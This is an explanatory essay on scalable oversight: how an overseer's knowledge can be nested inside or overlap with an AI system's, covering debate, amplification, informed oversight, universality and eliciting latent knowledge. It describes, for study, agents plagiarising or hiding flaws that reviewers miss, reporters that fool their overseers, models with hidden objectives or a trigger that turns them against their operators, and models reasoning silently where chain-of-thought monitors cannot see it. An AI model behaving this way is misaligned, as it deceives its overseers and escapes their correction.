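# Nested and overlapping knowledge between human overseers and the AI systems they supervise

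## What does it mean for one party's knowledge to contain another's?

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research concerned with how people can supervise AI systems whose abilities exceed their own. The overseer is the person, team or trusted model that judges, rewards or approves what an AI system does. Overseers often know less about the task than the system does, so researchers propose procedures to help them reach sound judgments anyway.

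Two of these procedures, debate and amplification, come up often. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge, acting as the overseer, picks the winner. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) introduced the method, which is meant to narrow the argument to a claim simple enough for the judge to settle directly. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving sub-questions to AI assistants and combining their answers. The combined answer is then used to train or check a stronger system.

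Both procedures assume something about what the overseer and the system each know. Knowledge is nested when the system knows everything useful that the overseer knows and more, and overlapping when each knows something useful that the other lacks. A procedure that works under one assumption can fail under the other, and proposals often leave the assumption unstated. Most of the vocabulary for stating it comes from statistics and economics, where David Blackwell's work of the early 1950s is still the starting point.

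### States and signals

Suppose two parties care about the same question, such as whether a software patch will break a client's system. The state is the full description of how things actually are. A signal is whatever a party observes that bears on the question, treated as a random variable because the party could have observed something else. An information structure is the joint distribution of the state and everyone's signals, which gives the probability of every possible combination.

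Suppose the overseer has spoken to the client and knows whether the client runs the old or the new version of a database. The AI system wrote a patch and knows which version it needs. The patch breaks if the client runs the other version.

| Overseer sees: client's version | AI system sees: patch's version | Does the patch break? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | no | 1/4 |
| old | new | yes | 1/4 |
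| new | old | yes | 1/4 |
| new | new | no | 1/4 |

An overseer who sees "old" can rule out the bottom two rows. The remaining two are equally likely and only one ends in a break, so the overseer's probability of a break is 50%. It is also 50% if the overseer sees "new", and the AI system's probability is 50% whichever version it sees. Neither signal alone helps predict a break, but together they leave only one row, so the two parties combined know for certain whether there is a break.

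Without the databases, this is the standard two-bit example, in which each party sees one random bit and the question is whether the bits differ. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses it to show that two honest, perfectly rational people can agree from the outset and still be far from what they would believe if they shared everything. In a version from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022), two people announce their beliefs to each other. Both say 1/2, which reveals nothing to either of them, so the exchange stops there. An overseer and an AI system that only report how confident they are would get stuck in the same way.

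### Nested and overlapping knowledge

If the AI system then reads the client's configuration file, it sees both columns of the table while the overseer still sees only one, so the overseer's knowledge is nested inside the system's. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) likewise defines a pair of experts as nested when the better-informed expert sees the other's signal and an additional private one.

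A slightly looser definition is more useful for oversight, because what matters is the question at hand. Write Y for the answer, S for the overseer's signal and T for the system's. The overseer's knowledge is nested in the system's when

Pr(Y | S, T) = Pr(Y | T)

for every pair of signals that can occur. Once the system's signal is on the table, the overseer's changes nothing. Swap S and T on the right-hand side and the nesting runs the other way. Knowledge overlaps when neither equation holds, so that each party would sometimes change its mind on learning what the other saw. The part that one party has and the other lacks is its private information. Despite the name, overlapping knowledge need not include anything shared, and in the table it doesn't.

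Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give an example with a die. One observer learns whether the roll was small (1 to 3) or large (4 to 6), and another learns whether it was even or odd. Neither can work out the other's signal from their own. If the question is which number came up, their knowledge overlaps. "Small" and "even" together mean a 2, which neither observer could tell alone. If the question is only whether the roll was small, the first observer already has the answer and the second has nothing to add, so the second's knowledge is nested in the first's. Whether one party's knowledge contains another's can therefore depend on the question, even when their signals stay the same.

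### The Blackwell order

People usually have a record of how well each party does separately, but not the joint distribution. The Blackwell order is the strongest ranking that such records can support. In this order, one signal is at least as informative as another if the second can be produced by adding noise to the first. Economists call the noisy copy a garbling. A signal can be written as a matrix Q whose rows are the states, whose columns are the signal's values, and whose entries are the probability of each value in each state. A signal with matrix R is a garbling of that signal when R = QM for some matrix M, which describes the added noise and has non-negative entries and rows that sum to one.

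Liang's example is a test that gives the right answer three times in four. Running it once is a garbling of running it twice, since anyone with two results can ignore the second. By Blackwell's theorem, R is a garbling of Q exactly when every decision maker, whatever their aims and prior beliefs, does at least as well with Q as with R. The second run doesn't always improve a decision. Someone who starts at even odds and only has to guess which of two states holds is right 75% of the time with either one run or two, because two conflicting results leave a toss-up.

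If one signal counts as better than another only when it is better for every possible decision, most pairs of signals can't be ranked. For example, a gambler betting on a number's size would rather learn whether it is small or large, while one betting on its parity would rather learn whether it is even or odd.

Even when the order ranks one signal above another, the lower-ranked signal may still add information. Liang describes a quantity with variance 1 that two parties measure, one with an error of variance 1 and the other with an error of variance 2. If the AI system has the more accurate measurement, the overseer's signal is a garbling of the system's, and the system does at least as well on every task. Whether the overseer can add anything depends on how the errors relate. If the overseer's error is the system's error plus further noise, the overseer adds nothing. If the two errors are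 independent, pooling the readings cuts the expected squared error from the system's 0.5 to 0.4. Each party's own accuracy is the same in both cases, so a benchmark on which an AI system beats human experts across the board doesn't establish that the experts' knowledge is nested in the system's.

*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) shows that one signal is more valuable than another, regardless of what else the decision maker can see, only if every value of the better signal either reveals the state or includes everything the other signal would have shown. The equation for nesting given above is weaker, because a third source of information could make useful what looked like noise in the overseer's signal. *Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2022) shows that when two parties are ranked by the Blackwell order, their signals can always be arranged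 so that the better-informed party knows everything the other knows. With more parties, this can be impossible when the diagram of who outranks whom contains a loop, so a panel of reviewers might be ranked by skill without it being possible for the senior ones to know everything the junior ones do.

### Substitutes and complements

Overlap means there is something to gain from pooling. How the gain arrives is a separate matter, and it decides whether half the information is worth having. Chen and Waggoner measure a signal by the expected payoff of someone who sees it and then takes the best available action. Call that V. Two signals A and B are substitutes if having one lowers the value of the other,

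V(A and B) − V(B) ≤ V(A) − V(nothing),

and complements if the inequality runs the other way. For a commuter wondering about rain, a barometer and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each tells much of what the other would. Temperature and dew point are complements: neither says much alone, but rain is likely when the two are close.

In the two-bit case, a forecast of 50% has a squared error of 1/4. Learning one bit alone leaves the error at 1/4, so the bit is worth zero. Learning the same bit when you already hold the other cuts the error to zero, so it is worth the full 1/4. The two bits are pure complements. In the case of two measuring instruments with independent errors, the overseer's reading alone cuts the expected error from 1 to about 0.67, a gain of a third. Adding it to the system's reading gives a gain of only a tenth. The two readings are therefore substitutes, and the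 two parties' knowledge still overlaps.

Nested signals are always substitutes, because the contained signal adds nothing to the one that contains it. Strict complements therefore occur only where the parties' knowledge overlaps but neither's contains the other's, and these are the difficult case for oversight. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, under a strong form of the substitutes condition, two parties who agree also hold beliefs close to those they would hold if they pooled all their information. Without that condition, agreement between an overseer and a system is no evidence that either is right.

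Real signals are often a mixture of substitutes and complements. Which label applies depends on the decision as well as the signals. Chen and Waggoner construct an example in which both parties hold a copy of one bit, and each also holds half of what is needed to work out a second. The signals are substitutes when the shared bit is slightly more valuable to predict, and complements when the second bit is more valuable. They also looked for non-trivial signals that would be substitutes in every decision problem, with largely negative results.

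### Lacking information and lacking ability

A judge may not know the answer because they lack information, as when they haven't read a document, or because they lack ability, as when they have read a proof but can't follow it. The two cases look the same to an observer, but the theory described so far covers only missing information.

In Liang's account, a party knows a claim if it is true in every state compatible with what the party has observed. Everyone therefore knows every consequence of what they have observed. They also know every mathematical theorem, since theorems are true in all states, so a proof could not teach them anything. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) raises this puzzle about computing in general: if the answer was already implicit in the axioms, what has the derivation added?

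*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to the reader's limits. It fixes the set of prediction rules the reader can use, then measures how much the data improves the best prediction those rules allow. If the set includes every possible rule, the result is Claude Shannon's standard measure of shared information. With a smaller set, the two measures can differ. For example, an encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does by Shannon's measure, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. It contains almost no usable information for a reader who can process language but cannot break the code. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information, which is impossible under Shannon's measure.

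A lack of ability can have the same effect as a lack of information. A reader who has an encrypted page but can't decrypt it predicts no better than a reader without the page. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of digits. The digits of a strong generator look random to any observer with realistic computing power and no seed. Either the seed or unlimited computing time would reveal the pattern, so a small piece of information can substitute for a great deal of ability.

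A lack of information resembles a lack of ability, but the two have different remedies. A judge who hasn't seen a document can be given it, while a judge who can't follow a proof needs the steps broken down. A judge who lacks the ability to solve a problem can also sometimes check a proposed answer, because some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. In the simplest form of public-key encryption, for example, someone who can't decrypt a message can still check a proposed plain text by encrypting it with the public key and comparing the result with the original encrypted message. A judge who hasn't seen a document has no such test for a claim about its contents unless somebody supplies one.

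Experimenters have often studied the information gap because it is easier to create than a gap in ability. OpenAI's first debate experiment, in which the judge saw only a few pixels of an image, openly used missing knowledge as a stand-in for missing ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, set up both gaps. In some of their tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and a tool confirmed that any passage they quoted was in it. In others, nobody had an article, and the gap came from using a weaker language model as the judge. Debate improved on the judge's unaided answers when there was a hidden article, but the results were mixed when there wasn't. Experiments with a hidden document are therefore weak evidence about whether debate helps a judge who can't follow the argument.

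### What an overseer may know that the system does not

In much of the theory, the overseer has no private information. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the usual starting assumption that people's true preferences are encoded by a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. Under that assumption, the overseer knows nothing that the AI could not work out for itself.

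People's own preferences are the most obvious candidate for something they know better than a model does, so it is odd to treat them as contained in the model's knowledge. People may also know more about local circumstances, such as a manager who knows that a client is about to cancel when that isn't in any file. Others learn things by direct observation, such as a nurse who sees a change in a patient's color that never reaches the record. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of empirical studies, notes that people have contextual information that models often lack. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) lists access to different inputs as a possible source of complementarity, where a human and an AI together judge more accurately than either alone. Their knowledge can overlap to different degrees, and in the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI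 Collaboration* (2026), more overlap narrows the range of AI skill in which the pair outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone.

The overseer's knowledge can also contain the AI system's. A team that builds a test environment knows which files are real and which are planted, while the AI system inside sees only the files. The system's knowledge of whether a given database is real is therefore nested in the team's. But the system probably knows everything the team knows about what a 4,000-line script does, and more. Whether to release the script on Friday may depend on both the code and a promise somebody made by telephone, in which case their knowledge overlaps. All three questions can come up in one afternoon with the same overseer and system, so which of them knows more depends on the question.

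### What supervision can promise

"Safe" oversight can mean several different things, and a procedure may deliver one of them without the rest.

Debate theorists usually aim to guarantee a correct verdict when both sides play well. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the work as designing rules that constrain the debaters and tell the judge how to evaluate their arguments, so that good play leads to the right answer. However, Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training has converged, and OpenAI conceded at the start that nothing ensures debaters will reach optimal play.

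A bound on error is a weaker guarantee than a correct verdict, and it can hold without any assumption about how the parties play. One kind of bound limits regret, which is how much a method's expected error exceeds that of someone who sees every signal and knows the information structure. For a person who hears two experts' forecasts and nothing else, Arieli and colleagues put the lowest achievable worst-case regret at 0.25 if the experts' signals can be related in any way, and at about 0.0225 if their knowledge is nested. Another kind limits the chance of accepting a false claim. In the protocol of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person accepts a model's answer based only on checks it has passed, each of which has a bounded chance of letting a false claim through.

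Neither guarantee restricts what else the overseer comes to believe. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that debaters who argue honestly for the right answer can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They can use these choices to serve another aim while the verdict stays correct. A limit on manipulation is therefore a separate guarantee, and testing it requires examining the whole transcript as well as the verdict.

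The last kind of promise is that the system has an incentive to defer, meaning that it does better by its own standards when it leaves a decision to the human. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when oversight should apply and treats the human as an active player, rather than as the passive judge used in debate. In the best-known model, the off-switch game, a system that is unsure what a person wants gains by letting that person switch it off. It gains because the person knows things it doesn't, so a system that already knew everything the person knew would learn nothing by waiting for the decision.

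## Must an overseer know everything the system knows?

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, gave an early and influential answer in two 2016 blog posts, "Adequate oversight" and "The informed oversight problem". He argued that the overseer must know everything the system knows that bears on whether the system has behaved well. Both posts concern reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, an overseer scores the action, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Oversight is adequate if the overseer knows enough to score the agent's actions correctly, and the informed oversight problem is how to give the overseer that knowledge.

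The standard example is plagiarism, which Rohin Shah retells in a 2020 issue of the Alignment Newsletter. An overseer wants original fiction, but the agent copies from a single book. The agent knows which book it used, but the overseer can't search every book, so the copied story gets a high score and training encourages more copying. A programmer's assistant that leaves a security hole in its code has the same advantage over a reviewer, who has to find the hole among thousands of lines.

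Training favors whatever scores well, including flaws that nobody notices, so oversight can fail even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents carry out safety research, optimization concentrates their mistakes among the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a short reference entry, puts the condition more exactly. The overseer B cares about some measure of value U and gives the agent A a reward B(y) for each action y. Maximizing the reward amounts to maximizing U, from A's perspective, if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A. Roughly, this means that A can't predict where the estimate is wrong. With S for the overseer's signal and T for the agent's, the condition becomes

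E[U(y) | S, T] = E[U(y) | S],

which is the nesting equation with the agent's knowledge inside the overseer's. Suppose the overseer values the copied story at 8 out of 10, and would value it at 1 after learning what the agent knows. The agent can foresee the error of 7 points, so it has a reason to copy.

Using an overseer who is smarter and better informed than the agent doesn't guarantee that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Christiano conceded that the overseer's initial advantage doesn't last. Once the agent starts thinking for itself, it can come across considerations that the overseer can't easily find. For example, an agent can multiply two very large random primes in a fraction of a second. It then knows the factors of the product, while an overseer who sees only the product may have no practical way to find them, even with far more computing power.

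The overseer might need to know less if penalties can make up for its ignorance. If copying gains the agent 1 point and the overseer catches it one time in a thousand, a penalty of more than 1,000 points makes copying lose points on average. William Saunders explores this general kind of solution in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. It requires the overseer to describe a set of hints, at least one of which would always expose what the agent is concealing, and it requires the agent to understand the altered rewards correctly. For plagiarism, the hints could be a list of all published books. Such a list is much harder to write for new kinds of security holes.

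### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed a way to keep the overseer ahead of the system. Their method, iterated amplification, trains a model with a person's help, without anyone having to supply correct answers to the hard questions.

1. H receives a question, breaks it into sub-questions, passes these to the current version of X, and combines the replies into an answer.
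2. A second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines replies, so that H only has to work through a sample of them.
3. The imitator and X together answer a large number of questions in the same way.
4. X trains on these question-and-answer pairs until it can give the answers directly, without the intermediate steps.

The improved X then assists H in the next round, where the team can take on harder questions. One of the paper's tasks gives the model a rule for rearranging items and asks where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. To find its position after 16 applications, H can ask X where it is after 8, then where an item starting there would be after 8 more. At first X answers at random, and the team gets only the simplest questions right. Those answers make slightly harder questions solvable, and the process repeats with harder questions each time.

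The method relies on the team of H and X knowing at least as much as the X it is training. Having X on the team to consult doesn't guarantee this, because H can use only what X reports when asked. Training can leave X with a useful rule of thumb that nobody taught it and that no sub-question brings out. X then knows something the team doesn't, and the overseer is again in the position of the reader with the copied story. The gap matters most when the team scores X's work instead of writing answers for it to copy, because X can then benefit from whatever the team fails to see.

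The 2018 experiments couldn't detect such a gap because they covered five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned all five without seeing correct answers, which shows that the bootstrapping works when a good way of splitting up the problem is known in advance. The experiments didn't test whether people can split up any problem that a trained model can solve. Christiano next set out to define what success would mean.

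### Epistemic dominance

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) asks when one set of beliefs counts as better informed than another. No realistic overseer can pass the most natural test, which is to have more accurate estimates on every question, because almost any true information makes some estimates less accurate. Suppose a die lands on 3. Someone who hasn't seen the roll gives a probability of 1/6 that it landed on 1. If they then correctly learn that the roll was between 1 and 3, they raise that probability to 1/3, which is further from the truth.

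Lucky guesses are another obstacle to requiring an overseer to share every true belief a system holds. The newsletter gives the example of two trivial programs, one of which asserts that P = NP (roughly, that every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve) while the other denies it. One of them must be right about a very deep question, although it has no good reason for its belief. An overseer who had to match every true belief of every simple program would have to match that one too.

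Christiano therefore defines the comparison from the viewpoint of a third party, who will be called the evaluator here. The overseer's beliefs dominate the system's, from the evaluator's viewpoint, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The symbols have the following meanings.

- E is the evaluator's expectation, meaning its best estimate of a quantity.
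- E₁ is the overseer's set of expectations, which can be pictured as an infinite table with an estimate for every quantity. E₂ is the same for the system.
- X is the quantity in question, such as the chance that a patch will break. Bounded means that it can't be arbitrarily large.
- Φ(E₁, E₂) is any piece of information about the two tables that the evaluator might receive. "Nice" properties are, roughly, those that are simple to define and that depend on finitely many entries to finite precision. The restriction helps to avoid paradoxes in which X refers to the overseer's own answer.

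The left-hand side is the evaluator's estimate of X after receiving the information, and the right-hand side is what the evaluator then expects the overseer's estimate to be. If the evaluator learns that the overseer puts X at about 0.2 and the system puts it at about 0.9, the right-hand side is about 0.2, so the evaluator's own estimate must also be about 0.2. The equation must hold for every such Φ, so nothing in the system's table may give the evaluator a reason to depart from the overseer's answer.

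If everyone shares a prior, reasons perfectly, and can recover the signals from the tables, this reduces to the nesting equation. Christiano's version is broader because it compares beliefs instead of observations. He says he is particularly interested in the different inferences agents can draw from the same data, so dominance covers a lack of ability as well as information.

Dominance gives the overseer's rewards the property that informed oversight needs. In the newsletter's version of the argument, the overseer rewards each action a with E₁[U(a)], its own estimate of the action's value. If the agent picks the action with the highest reward, the overseer rates that action at least as high as any alternative. The evaluator trusts the overseer over the agent, whatever it hears about either, so it also expects the chosen action to be at least as good as any alternative. The agent can't gain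 by plagiarizing, because an overseer whose beliefs dominate the agent's would know about the copying.

### Ascription universality

The definition still needs a way to find out what a system believes. Christiano treats the overseer's answers to questions as its beliefs. That won't work for the system, which might not report its beliefs or use language at all, so he considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. If a program returns 1 for the number 113327, and would have returned 0 had that number not been prime, someone could say that the program knows the number is prime. A chess program's moves might show that it rates one position above another. The method of ascribing beliefs must not supply the knowledge itself. The newsletter gives the example of a program that answers "yes" to everything, which doesn't know Fermat's Last Theorem just because it says "yes" when asked about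 it.

No single overseer can dominate every possible computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore matches each computation C with an overseer A[C], whose resources scale with C's and ideally exceed them only slightly. The family A is ascription universal, from the evaluator's viewpoint, if for every C, A[C] dominates every set of beliefs that anyone could reasonably ascribe to C. Candidates for A include debate and HCH, an idealized form of amplification in which people delegate to teams of people who can delegate in turn.

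An overseer might catch up with a trained model by checking the model's rules against the training data. Suppose training finds a program that predicts well by applying a few rules, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. A team with access to the training data can work out how well these rules explain it. If they explain it much better than the alternatives, the team has reason to believe them and can follow the program's deductions to the same conclusions. Christiano is more worried about programs that work by methods for which no clear argument exists. To use what such a program has learned, the team has to find out what its internal quantities stand for. He hopes this search would take little more effort than finding the program did, but he calls the discussion speculative.

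Some dangers remain even with a universal overseer. The newsletter describes an agent that behaves well until it sees the factors of a particular large number, then turns on its operators. During training the agent may not know, in any useful sense, that it will do this, so there is nothing for the overseer to know either. The newsletter also reports Evan Hubinger's point that training could compress a search for ways to deceive into something like a lookup table, to which nobody would ascribe beliefs. The overseer would then have to dominate the whole training process as well as the finished model. Dominance also depends on the evaluator's trust, so an evaluator who is persuaded by invalid arguments can regard a poor overseer as universal.

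### Knowledge that only the evaluator has

The formula also requires the overseer to know everything the evaluator knows. Suppose the evaluator has tossed a coin and seen heads, and let X be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The evaluator's estimate of X is 1, but an overseer who hasn't seen the coin estimates 1/2, so the two sides of the equation differ and dominance fails. Christiano accepts that a debate he judges may be universal from his own viewpoint, but one that Alice judges can't be unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows.

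Coin tosses are harmless, and one reader of the post suggested a weaker condition that would ignore them:

E[X | E₁[X]] = E[X | E₁[X], Φ(E₁, E₂)].

Here the evaluator may add its own facts to the overseer's answer, so the answer only has to include everything else the evaluator could learn from the overseer and the system. A reply to the comment gives a counterexample, which also works for the previous section's software patch with slightly different numbers.

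Suppose the evaluator knows that the client runs the new database. The overseer doesn't know which version the client has, but has studied the patch and found that it breaks 2% of the time on the old version and 90% of the time on the new one. When asked whether the patch will break for this client, the overseer averages the two and says 46%. The evaluator can't tell from that figure which version the patch tends to break on, but would know that the risk is 90% if the overseer also gave the two separate figures. The overseer knew something useful and left it out of the answer, so the weaker condition fails as well.

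The evaluator in this example could have avoided the problem by asking about the new version. Overlapping knowledge is manageable when the person with the private fact can see that it matters and include it in the question. It is harder to manage when the fact seems irrelevant, or when the person uses it but can't state it, as with an experienced engineer's sense that a design looks wrong.

The difficulty grows when designers limit what the people inside the scheme can see. Christiano expects that showing people arbitrarily complex material would lead to bad behavior, so he would rather restrict them to a small set of inputs that they can handle sensibly. But people have some knowledge and know-how that they can use only when they see a large amount of material at once. A doctor who reads a patient's file one line at a time, for example, loses much of their usefulness. The restricted team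 then lacks things that the unrestricted evaluator knows, so it isn't universal from that evaluator's viewpoint.

Christiano proposes judging the scheme from an equally restricted viewpoint and then arguing that this viewpoint is good enough. He admits that the second step risks begging the question. A reader objected that there was no reason to trust a viewpoint poorer than one's own. The reply was that learning that an AI looks safe to anyone with little knowledge of chemistry should be fairly reassuring, even though the AI might still cause a disaster that any chemist could see coming. The same reply described the need to show that the restricted viewpoint is good enough as an artifact of a deficient definition.

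A guarantee of this kind depends on what the evaluator knows. In Christiano's example, Google's engineers might justifiably conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees. The engineers can design the product to defer to users on points of disagreement, but their judgment that it does so still depends on their own knowledge.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

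Universality requires an overseer who knows everything the system knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote for the Alignment Research Center in 2021, instead assumes that the model knows more than the overseer and considers how to get it to report what it knows.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show if the machinery carries out a given plan. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor may represent this trick internally, since it needs to model the room to predict the video. The owner, who sees only the video, thinks the diamond is safe. The owner's knowledge is nested in the predictor's, because the video can be computed from the predictor's internal state,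 which also contains much that the video doesn't show.

The developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. This training could produce an honest reporter, which translates what the predictor knows into plain language. It could also produce what the report calls a human simulator, which works out what the video will look like and predicts what a person watching it would say.

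Whenever the person's label is correct, the two reporters give the same answer and score equally well, so the training data do not favor the honest one. Their answers differ when the person would be fooled, and those are the cases a reporter is built to handle. If such cases are added to the training data by mistake, training penalizes the honest reporter. For example, if a person labels a video "diamond present" when the thief has already taken the diamond, the simulator's answer matches the label and the honest reporter's does not.

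More data of the same kind doesn't help, so researchers have looked for other ways training might favor honesty. People with better tools, perhaps including amplification, could label harder cases, but there may always be a trick that the predictor understands and they don't. Developers could also favor simpler or faster reporters, but translating from an alien way of representing the world might be more complicated than imitating a person. The report describes situations in which the simulator is the simpler or faster reporter, and it treats the worst case as unsolved.

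Training would be further complicated if the owner knew something the predictor didn't. Suppose the owner has replaced the diamond with a replica and labels the cases accordingly, but the predictor has no information about the swap. An honest account of what the predictor knows would then contradict a correct label, so training would push the reporter away from honesty and toward guessing what the owner will say. The vault example avoids this because the owner knows nothing relevant that the predictor lacks.

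Researchers have made progress on milder versions of this problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim of exploiting known biases in the systems that score AI answers. They then asked four teams that didn't know the aim to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data.

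*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues (2025), studied models that act on a fact but deny knowing it. One model adapts its replies to a female user while denying that it knows the user's gender. Many of the methods the researchers tried helped an auditor guess the secret. One of the most effective was to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues built something closer to the imagined reporter. They trained a language model to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activity. It recovered facts that further training had added to the other model, even though it had never been trained on models with such additions.

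These results show that models can contain knowledge they don't reveal unprompted, and that outsiders can often extract it. But the experimenters chose the secrets, so they could tell when a method had worked. The secrets were also simple enough to state in a sentence. In these tests, what the model knows is also what a person would recognize as the answer, so a method's success doesn't show which of the two it finds.

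*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025), uses no human labels. The method searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On tests of math checking and truthfulness, it did about as well as training on correct labels. This is encouraging for the vault, since the method does not depend on what a person would say. But it can only bring out distinctions that the model already makes. When the researchers invented an arbitrary personal preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because the preference was private information that the model did not have.

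### Thinking that leaves no record

For several years, overseers have had an easier way to learn what a model knows. They can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This shows them some of what the model discovers along the way, which partly makes up for the loss that Christiano conceded in 2016. It also fits his practical version of universality, in which the overseer can inspect a transcript of the computation it is trying to match. How much the chain of thought helps depends on how well it reflects the model's reasoning.

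In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI's summary of the work, says that developers typically use one AI agent to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning.

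*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a test in which models had to solve math problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, and the model itself may take far less time. A monitor that relies on written reasoning would now miss long reasoning that models used to write out.

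Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues found the same trend across frontier models. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they report that the length of task models can complete without a chain of thought, measured by how long it takes a human, has doubled roughly every year. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) traced this ability partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing anything down, and some architecture changes have the same effect. The researchers call this ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

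An overseer can check the answer to a math competition problem without seeing how the model reached it, so losing sight of the reasoning is tolerable in that case. The overseer can't check a recommendation to approve a drug or merge a large change to a codebase in the same way. They need to know what the model noticed and set aside before making the recommendation, and a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of thinking silently may have noticed a lot.

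## What does debate guarantee, and what must the debaters know about the judge?

Debate lets a judge check a recommendation without access to the reasoning that produced it, because a second system looks for flaws. The 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

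Suppose a ledger has 1,048,576 entries. One AI debater, Alice, states a total, and the other, Bob, says it is wrong. The judge can add two numbers and look up one entry, but has no time to add up the whole ledger.

1. Alice states a sub-total for each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total.
2. If her total is false, at least one sub-total must be false too. Bob picks one, and the dispute moves to that half.
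3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one entry is left. This takes 20 rounds, because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰.
4. The judge looks up the entry. Alice wins if it matches her figure, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

An honest Alice can't lose, because all her sub-totals are true and every path leads to a true entry. A dishonest Alice loses to any Bob who can work out which half contains the error. The judge does 20 additions and one look-up. In OpenAI's own example, the question is how many prime numbers there are below some large number, and the judge's last step is to test whether a single number is prime.

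The general result concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "Moderate" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves is an example. The judge is a program H that must finish in a similarly moderate amount of time. A debate about question q has the answer "yes" when

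∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice can guarantee a win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge rules for her. With a moderate number of turns, conditions of this form cover exactly the problems in PSPACE. The judge alone could handle only the problems it can solve quickly, and almost all computer scientists believe these are a much smaller class.

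The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. OpenAI presented the result as an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little of a debate the judge needs to read. In their protocol, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step of a computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. If there are 1,048,576 steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to get Alice's result for that step and its two inputs, which is enough to check it. When the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits under any protocol. The protocol reduces only the judge's reading, since the debaters still have to produce the whole transcript.

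### The judge as an oracle

Everyone in the ledger example can consult the same ledger, but many questions also depend on human judgment. Debate theorists represent that judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives both the judge and the debaters access to the oracle. A human rater answers the judge's questions, while the debaters use what they learned in training to predict what a rater would say.

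This makes the judge's knowledge nested in the debaters', so the judge gives them a reason to be honest but no new information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may be unable to make such accurate predictions.

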